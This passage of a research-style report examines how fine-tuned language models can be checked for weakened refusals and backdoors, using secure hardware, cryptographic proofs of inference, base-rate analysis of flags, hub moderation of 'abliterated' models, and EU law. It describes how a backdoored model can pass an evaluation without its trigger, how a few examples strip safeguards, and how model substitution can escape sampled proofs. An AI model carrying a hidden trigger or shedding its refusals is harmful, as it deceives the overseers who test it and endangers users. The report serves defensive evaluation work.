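The table shows who holds what in each design, and who can put questions to the tuned model and read its answers.

| Design | Training data | Adapter | Key | Who can run a benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frery and colleagues | Owner | Owner | Owner | Owner |
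| Zhang and colleagues | Maker | Maker | User | Maker and user |
| Liu and colleagues | Participants | Participants, and most of it readable by the server | Participants | Participants |

A company that hosted a fully encrypted tuned model would be in a worse position than any of these testers. It could not inspect the weight change ΔW, and if it encrypted a benchmark's requests and ran them through the model, it would have to rely on the key holder to decrypt the answers. The key holder may well be the model's maker, who has an interest in reporting a good score.

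None of the three papers tests the tuned model for weakened refusals or backdoors. Frery and colleagues checked that training worked, Zhang and colleagues measured how accurately their model sorted messages, and Liu and colleagues measured general ability and resistance to reconstruction. No published safety test appears to cover tuned weights that stay encrypted throughout.

Researchers have instead looked for ways to let an owner show that a test result is genuine while keeping the weights secret. Some of this work builds on encryption. *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) argues that a service that already runs a model on hidden inputs can also check which model it ran with little extra computation. Two other approaches, secure hardware and mathematical proofs, have working prototypes for benchmarks or single answers.

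### Running the test inside secure hardware

A trusted execution environment is a sealed-off part of a computer whose memory stays encrypted, so even the computer's operator can't look inside. Its chip can sign a statement of which program is running there. In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) use such an environment to run benchmarks on secret models.

The model's owner encrypts the weights and sends them to the sealed environment. The auditor does the same with the questions and the marking program. The environment decrypts everything, runs the test and publishes the score, along with hashes of the model, the questions and the program. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file, and changing the file changes the hash. When a customer uses the model later, another sealed environment checks that the model's hash matches the published one and stops if it doesn't. Each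 answer comes with a signed statement that links it to the tested model and its score.

The auditor never sees the weights, and the questions are hidden from the owner so that the owner can't train the model to pass them. If the hospital were the customer, the engineer would know that the summariser in use was the one the auditor had tested. But the environment has to decrypt the weights to run the model, so everyone has to trust the company that makes the hardware. Schnabl and colleagues cite several successful attacks on hardware of this kind.

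The prototype ran Llama-3.1-8B on Amazon's secure hardware, with 500 prompts for each of three benchmarks. It processed 1.84 tokens per second at $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, about 48 times the cost of a GPU, which processed 202 tokens per second at $0.12 per 100,000. The paper's summary gives a figure of 21.7 times, which compares an ordinary CPU with a GPU and leaves out the secure hardware, which more than doubles the cost. The researchers expect the overhead to fall to about five times with GPUs that have built-in secure environments.

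Even the slow prototype is affordable for a small benchmark. Processing the 66,000 tokens of HEx-PHI would take about ten hours and cost less than $4. A weekly red-teaming session with thousands of long conversations would be harder to justify.

Schnabl and colleagues had to test a compressed copy of the model, with each weight stored in 4 bits, because of memory limits. Compression made little difference to the safety result: the copy gave toxic answers to 12 of 500 prompts, and the uncompressed model to 13. But the copy scored 51.4% on a general knowledge test, compared with 58.9% for the uncompressed model. The system can certify that one model is a compressed copy of the other, but not that the two behave alike, so a hospital that uses the uncompressed model has a score for a slightly different one.

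The marking program also releases only one overall result, so the engineer could not read the answers that changed from safe to harmful after tuning or check them for the judge's mistakes.

### Proving an answer with mathematics

Cryptographic proofs remove the need to trust a chip maker. The owner first publishes a commitment, such as a hash, that fixes the weights without revealing them. For each answer, the owner proves that the committed weights give that answer to that question. Anyone can check the proof without having the weights. If the proof is zero-knowledge, it reveals nothing about the weights.

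*Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) applies this to benchmarks. The owner can publish every answer with its proof, and readers can work out the score. An owner who wants to keep the answers private can publish only the score, but must also prove that the answers were marked correctly, which takes more work. On refusal benchmarks, another language model often does the marking.

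The method was very slow for language models. A proof for a single token from nanoGPT, a toy model with 250,000 parameters, took 46 minutes. If 150 of the 200 tokens in each HEx-PHI exchange belong to the answer, the benchmark's 330 exchanges need 49,500 proofs, which would take more than four years on one machine at that speed.

Proofs have become much faster since then, mostly through systems built for language models. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) gives a proving time for an earlier system called zkLLM, and *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) measures one called DeepProve. Two larger systems appeared in November 2026. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve, and *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) described a competitor and compared the two. The proving times in the table come from different hardware,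 so they are only roughly comparable.

| System | Model | Text covered | Proving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| South and colleagues | nanoGPT | 1 token | 2,781 s |
| zkLLM | Llama-2-7B | One run of the model | 388 s |
| DeepProve | GPT-2 Large | 16 tokens | 526 s |
| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B | 4,096 tokens | 92.5 s |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 400.7 billion parameters | 24 texts of 1,024 tokens | about 220 s |

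Proving still takes far longer than running the model. Solberg reports that Sable takes 41 to 50 times as long to prove tokens as to compute them, and Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, gives FlashProve's overhead as 70 to 95 times. But Sable's proof for 4,096 tokens costs only 6.4 cents. If short texts take the same time and money per token, proving all the HEx-PHI answers would take about 25 minutes and cost about a dollar.

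Sable's proofs are not zero-knowledge, and Solberg estimates that about 20,000 of them would reveal the weights, which is a serious drawback for an owner who wants to keep them secret. Sable therefore suits public models, whose weights the engineer could download and test. FlashProve hides the weights, but by default each proof covers only one token, and the model must always pick the most likely token. An optional setting checks a whole reply by a looser standard. FlashProve can't detect whether someone has cut a reply short, while Sable covers the complete reply, including any random choices.

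Both systems also replace the model with a version that uses only whole numbers, because ordinary computer arithmetic can give slightly different results on different machines. For Qwen2.5-32B, Sable's version chose the same next token as the original 86.3% of the time. A refusal score for the original therefore doesn't carry over, so the hospital would need a test of the version it uses.

Owners who can accept less certainty can use faster checks. The method in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* opens only the values along a path through the network. Committing to a complete run takes 5.8 milliseconds, compared with more than six minutes for a zkLLM proof. But each check reveals the weights on the path and could presumably miss an error elsewhere in the network.

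### Checking the model in use

A proved benchmark score is evidence about later answers only if the owner can show that the same weights produced both. South and colleagues suggest that the owner give answers immediately and prove them only when a customer asks. Each proof covers one answer, so the customer should randomly choose which answers to challenge.

If the hospital summarised 2,000 notes a day and demanded a proof for each, at Sable's speed for 4,096 tokens, the proofs would take 51 hours of computing and cost $128 every day. Suppose it challenged 60 notes instead. If the owner had used a different model for 5% of the notes, the chance of catching at least one would be

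1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.95

The 60 proofs would take about an hour and a half and cost less than $4. A substitution in only one note a day would almost always go undetected, since any particular note has a 3% chance of being among the 60.

### What a genuine score can still miss

South and colleagues write that such a certificate is "only as useful as the evaluation itself." The owner of a backdoored model could truthfully prove that it has a low harmful response rate without the trigger, and later proofs would confirm to customers that they were using the same model, which would still contain the backdoor. Secure hardware and proofs also don't correct a judge's errors, because they show only that the judge gave those scores.

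An owner could also prove how the model was trained, as Goldwasser and colleagues proposed for backdoors. *VeriLoRA* (2025) presents a system for LoRA that proves every step of the tuning without revealing the data or the weights. It has run on models with billions of parameters. A valid proof would show that the maker did not edit the adapter by hand after training. It would not show that the training data was harmless, because a maker could tune the summariser on poisoned notes, do every calculation correctly, and still produce a valid proof.

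## From test results to a decision

A test's error rates are not enough to decide whether to approve a fine-tuned model, because the chance that a flagged model is harmful also depends on how common harmful models are. Suppose a company that sells fine-tuning receives 10,000 tuned models, 100 of them harmful, and uses a test with a 1% false positive rate. The test would wrongly flag about 99 of the 9,900 harmless models. At the same false positive rate, Egler and colleagues' auditing agent detected 56.2% of harmful models when it had the training data and all its tools, and 19.4% when it had only a refusal benchmark.

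With the data, the test catches 56 of the 100 harmful models and misses 44. It also flags 99 of the 9,900 harmless ones, so only 56 of its 155 flags, or 36%, are correct. Without the data, it catches 19, misses 81 and still flags 99 harmless models, so about 16% of its flags are correct.

In general, if p is the share of models that are harmful, d the detection rate and f the false positive rate, the share of flags that are right is

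pd / (pd + (1 − p)f)

The table repeats the calculation for other values of p. (The percentages come from the unrounded numbers.)

| Harmful models in 10,000 | Training data available | Caught | Missed | Wrongly flagged | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | Yes | 562 | 438 | 90 | 86% |
| 1,000 | No | 194 | 806 | 90 | 68% |
| 100 | Yes | 56 | 44 | 99 | 36% |
| 100 | No | 19 | 81 | 99 | 16% |
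| 10 | Yes | 6 | 4 | 100 | 5% |
| 10 | No | 2 | 8 | 100 | 2% |

Some faults are much rarer than one in a thousand. Faisal (2026), in *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan*, reports that a security researcher scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face in November 2026 and found five malicious ones. A test with a 1% false positive rate would have flagged about 32,700 harmless repositories. The five contained ordinary malware, which a specialist can confirm by examining the file. A suspected backdoor in the weights is much harder to confirm, and nobody knows how many models on Hugging Face have one.

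### How likely is likely enough

Blocking a flagged model makes sense if the harm it would probably prevent is greater than the loss it would probably cause an honest customer. If q is the chance that the flagged model is harmful, L the damage from releasing a harmful model and B the cost of blocking a harmless one, the company should block when

qL > (1 − q)B

That is true if L is more than about 1.8 times B at q = 36%, about 5 times B at 16%, and about 50 times B at 2%. A flag from the same test can therefore justify blocking a model that might help someone make a weapon, but not one that might be rude.

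The same reasoning applies to models that pass. When 1% of models are harmful, passing the test with the data lowers a model's chance of being harmful to 0.45%, while passing the benchmark alone lowers it only to 0.82%. Suppose the hospital's engineer thinks that using a harmful summariser would be 200 times as bad as rejecting a sound one. The engineer should then accept an adapter only if its chance of being harmful is below about 0.5%, so a pass from the benchmark alone would not be enough.

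B is fairly small for the engineer, because the hospital can try another adapter or tune one on its own notes. A company that blocks a paying customer's model loses more, so the engineer and the company could reasonably make different decisions about the same file.

### Rates outside the experiment

All these figures assume that the published error rates hold in practice, which is doubtful. The 1% false positive rate rests on a single false alarm, and the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.03% to 5.4%. If 100 of 10,000 models are harmful, that would mean 3 to 535 false alarms, and the share of flags that are correct could be as high as 95% or as low as 10%.

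The detection rate could be too low or too high. It comes from eight tunings that were unusually hard to catch, so the test should do better if most real offenders are cruder. But if half of the real offenders use a method that the test never detects, and it catches 56.2% of the rest, it will find only 28 of the 100, and 22% of its flags will be correct.

A company could learn more about the harmful models its test misses by giving a random sample of approved models a much more thorough audit. Reviewing only the flagged models would show how many flags were wrong, but not how many harmful models were missed. If only 1 in 100 models is harmful, the sample would have to be large. For example, if 44 of 9,845 approved models are harmful, a random sample of 200 would include fewer than one of them on average.

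### When a false alarm is a real fault

Researchers usually count a flag as a false positive if the model's maker meant no harm, even when the tuning has weakened refusals, as it did with Alpaca. Under a broader definition of harm, such a flag would be correct.

The choice of definition greatly changes the error rates. Suppose 1,980 of the 9,900 models with honest makers have lost some of their safeguards, and 60 of the 99 "false" flags are on those models. Both columns below use the same test and the same 155 flags.

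| | Harmful means bad intent | Harmful means weakened safeguards or bad intent |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful models | 100 | 2,080 |
| Caught | 56 | 116 |
| Detection rate | 56% | 6% |
| False positive rate | 1% | 0.5% |
| Flags that are right | 36% | 75% |

Under the broader definition, most flags are right, but the test misses almost all the faults. A company that wants to find saboteurs would judge this test quite differently from one that wants every model to refuse dangerous requests.

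The broader definition also needs a limit on how much weakening is acceptable. With a fixed limit on the harmful response rate, a model that is no worse than its base could fail, while one whose rate has risen from 1% to 4% could pass. With a limit on the rise, a tuned model with a very high rate would pass if its base were just as bad.

Sometimes the purpose of fine-tuning is to make a model refuse less. For example, a model that helps a security team examine malware has to discuss malware. A tester needs to know who will use the model and for what before calling weaker refusals a failure.

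The response to a fault should depend on its cause. An honest maker whose tuning weakened the safeguards needs to know which requests the model now answers, and might be able to fix the problem. If the maker planted the fault, a detailed report could help them with their next attempt.

### What to do with a flagged model

The simplest response is to block every flagged model. In the first example, this would take models away from 99 honest customers. Fine-tuning a model cost Egler and colleagues $120 on average, so at that price the customers would lose about $12,000 in tuning fees, plus the time they spent preparing the data.

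False alarms would probably affect the same kinds of customer repeatedly. If the agent's high scores for the harmless protein and Kashmiri tunings are typical, biologists and speakers of less common languages would be wrongly flagged more often than other customers, and resubmitting the same model would not help much.

A person can review the flagged models before the company blocks any. At two hours each, the 155 models would take one person nearly eight weeks. Suppose the reviewer confirms 90% of the harmful models and clears 90% of the harmless ones. The company would block about 50 harmful models and 10 harmless ones, so five in six blocks would be right. That is a large improvement, but 90% is optimistic for backdoors, because a reviewer who doesn't know the trigger may see only normal answers. Honest customers would have to wait for the review, and a reviewer who reads their conversations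 or data would intrude on their privacy.

The company could ask the owners of flagged models for their training data, but this would miss 81 of the 100 harmful models in the example, which have already passed the benchmark. Lowering the cut-off would help a little. In Egler and colleagues' experiments, the benchmark caught 29.4% of harmful models at a false positive rate of 5%. At those rates, the company would ask 524 owners for their data, and 495 of them would have done nothing wrong.

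Some honest owners would have to refuse to share their training data. A hospital, for example, may have no right to hand over its patients' notes. A dishonest owner could agree and send harmless data that the model was not trained on. Treating refusal as a sign of guilt would therefore punish honest owners and miss this kind of deception. An owner who can't share the data could let the auditor's software read it on the owner's computers and return only a report, but the auditor would still have to trust that the model was trained on that data.

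The last option is to release the model and monitor it in use. Honest customers can start work at once, and the monitor may catch a backdoor that the tests before release missed. But someone has to deal with the alarms. At the false positive rates that Zhong and Raghunathan measured for their monitor on ordinary conversations, a hospital that summarised 2,000 notes a day would get 4 to 14 false alarms daily. If the monitor also held back the flagged summaries, doctors might have to wait for them.

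Monitoring suits harm that somebody can still stop or undo after an alarm. It makes less sense for a model that might give out instructions for a weapon, since one answer could be enough to cause the harm.

### Companies that run models and hubs that share them

A company that tunes models for its customers and keeps the weights has all these options. It can refuse to deploy a model, or switch it off for everyone if it discovers a fault later.

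A public hub has less control because its users download the files. Hugging Face has said that when its community flags a model as high risk, it considers making the model less visible, asking the owner to make it private, restricting who can download it, or disabling access. None of these measures affects copies that people already have. Users downloaded the five malicious models in Faisal's account 2,428 times before the hub disabled them, and one copy was still available on another service, Ollama, when the article appeared.

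Removing a model can prompt people to make more copies. According to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*, the model-sharing site Civitai, under pressure from payment processors, announced in May 2025 that it would ban models of real people. Users organised an archive, downloaded the models and reuploaded them to Hugging Face. Civitai had given the original uploaders some notice before removing the files, which was fair to them but left time for copying.

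A hub therefore gains more from testing a model before anyone can download it than from testing it later. It could briefly hold back any upload that a weight screen flags while it runs a better test, but this would delay many honest uploaders. A hospital has more control over its own copy than the hub does, because its engineer can block the file inside the hospital whether or not the hub acts.

Anyone can report a model to the hub, but Hugging Face's *Moderation* page explains that reporting a repository opens a public discussion. The discussion warns other users about a bad model, but a mistaken report embarrasses an honest maker. An engineer whose only evidence is a high score from a weight screen should probably look for bad answers from the model before reporting it.

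### Models that advertise the fault

The hub can identify thousands of models without safeguards by their tags, without testing them. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, reports that in July 2026 the hub had more than 6,500 models tagged "abliterated", "uncensored" or "heretic", which mean someone has removed the safeguards. Many more than that remained in November, when the article appeared in the newsletter *Transformer*.

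Other counts are similar, but they use different search terms, so comparing them can't show a trend. Casper (2025), in *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, gives about 7,000 for models explicitly tuned to lack safeguards. WYSU's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026), an NPR report from May, does show growth, from about 600 models labelled "abliterated" in 2024 to over 6,000.

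The hub's content policy restricts some of these models. The clause reproduced in ConductAtlas' *Platform Abuse and Security Violations* bans content designed to damage systems or gain unauthorised access to them, and content that attempts to "transmit or generate malicious code". This clearly covers a model sold as a tool for breaking into systems. It is less clear whether it covers a general model that would write malware, or anything else, if asked.

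Another part of the policy, quoted in ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy*, requires uploaders to take "appropriate steps" beforehand to minimise the risk that their models could produce child sexual exploitation or pro-terror material. An uploader might well need to test a model to meet that duty, but the quoted passage specifies neither a test nor a pass mark. The hub can remove content and suspend accounts.

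Enforcement looks uneven. *Hugging Face遭揭露藏網絡攻擊AI模型 開源安全風險浮現* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese report on the *Transformer* article, says that in early October the hub removed a version of the Chinese model GLM-5.3 that its maker had openly marketed for offensive cyber operations. Other models by the same maker stayed up, including one advertised as refusing only 7.5% of harmful requests. The maker had apparently measured refusals much as a safety tester would.

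People disagree about whether the hub should remove them all. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who develops a program for removing safeguards, told NPR that the models are tools and that keeping them for the powerful alone would "lock in power structures forever". Security researchers and the police also have legitimate uses for them. But 何 cites Catherine Flick, a professor of ethics and games technology, who thinks the possible benefits don't outweigh the risks and points out that nobody can control a model after its release.

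The risk grows as the models improve. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, updated in October 2026, reports that researchers think China's embrace of downloadable models is closing its capability gap with the United States. 何 reports that, in Anthropic's tests, GLM-5.3 produced working attacks on known browser flaws in 12% of attempts and complied with every harmful request once its safeguards were gone.

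Deleting the labelled models would make them harder for casual users to find, but would not stop determined ones. The University of Waterloo's *Tests raise fears open AI models could be ‘used at scale’* (2026) reports that researchers defeated the safeguards of all 21 popular downloadable models they tested. A strict rule might also encourage makers to drop the labels, and testers would then have to find the models without them.

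### Whether the law requires a test

The European Union's rules for general-purpose AI models will rarely require someone who fine-tunes a model to test it. The EU's AI Act puts most of the relevant duties on a model's "provider", meaning whoever develops the model, or has it developed, and places it on the market under their own name. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain when someone who modifies somebody else's model also becomes a provider.

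That happens only if the change makes a significant difference to the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a guide, the European Commission uses a threshold of more than a third of the computing used to train the original model. If the modifier can't find out or estimate how much computing the original model took, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ arithmetic operations for the most advanced models and a third of 10²³ for others.

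An adapter falls far below this limit. For a given model, the computing needed is roughly proportional to the amount of training text. Suppose the hospital's base model was trained on 15 trillion tokens, and the adapter's maker trained the adapter on 10,000 notes of 1,000 tokens each, going through them three times. That is 30 million tokens, or 1/500,000 of the original training. The maker would need about 5 trillion tokens to pass the limit.

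The amount of computing used to fine-tune a model is a poor guide to whether it has lost its safeguards, since Qi and colleagues removed most of GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals by fine-tuning it on ten examples. The European Commission's *General FAQ* nevertheless treats the one-third computing limit as the deciding test and says most fine-tuning will create no provider duties. Someone could still argue that removing the safeguards from a very advanced model significantly changes its systemic risk, however little computing it takes. The FAQ also says the guidelines are not legally binding, so the EU's Court of Justice could read the Act differently.

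Even above the limit, most modifiers would mainly have to document the change, including any testing, and publish a summary of the new training data. Free and open-source models are exempt from the documentation but not from the summary, which would at least give a tester some idea of what the model learned from. Only providers of models with "systemic risk" must evaluate them and try to make them misbehave. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations is in this class. A modifier who became the provider of such a model would have the full set of duties.

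The hub has no provider duties for models that other people upload, because the guidelines treat the uploader as the provider. When a customer tunes a model through a company's service, who counts as the provider depends on the case, and control of the weights may be an important factor. The company keeps the weights, so it could remain responsible.

Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reports that the European Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. It can evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. If the hospital builds the summariser into a medical system, it may have separate duties under the AI Act's rules for AI systems or under other laws. According to the European Parliament's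 *AI Act* (2025) timeline, updated in October 2026, the Act will not take full effect until 2028.

商傳媒's *AI安全擔憂之際 Abliteration反其道推「不說不」模型* (2026) describes a voluntary US federal scheme, introduced in August 2026, for checking the safety of major developers' new models before release. The scheme excludes open-source models, and when the article appeared in September, no federal policy required developers to build in particular safeguards. The article also reports that a start-up had just released a commercial version of GLM-5.3 without the usual refusals, for work such as offensive hacking and red-teaming.
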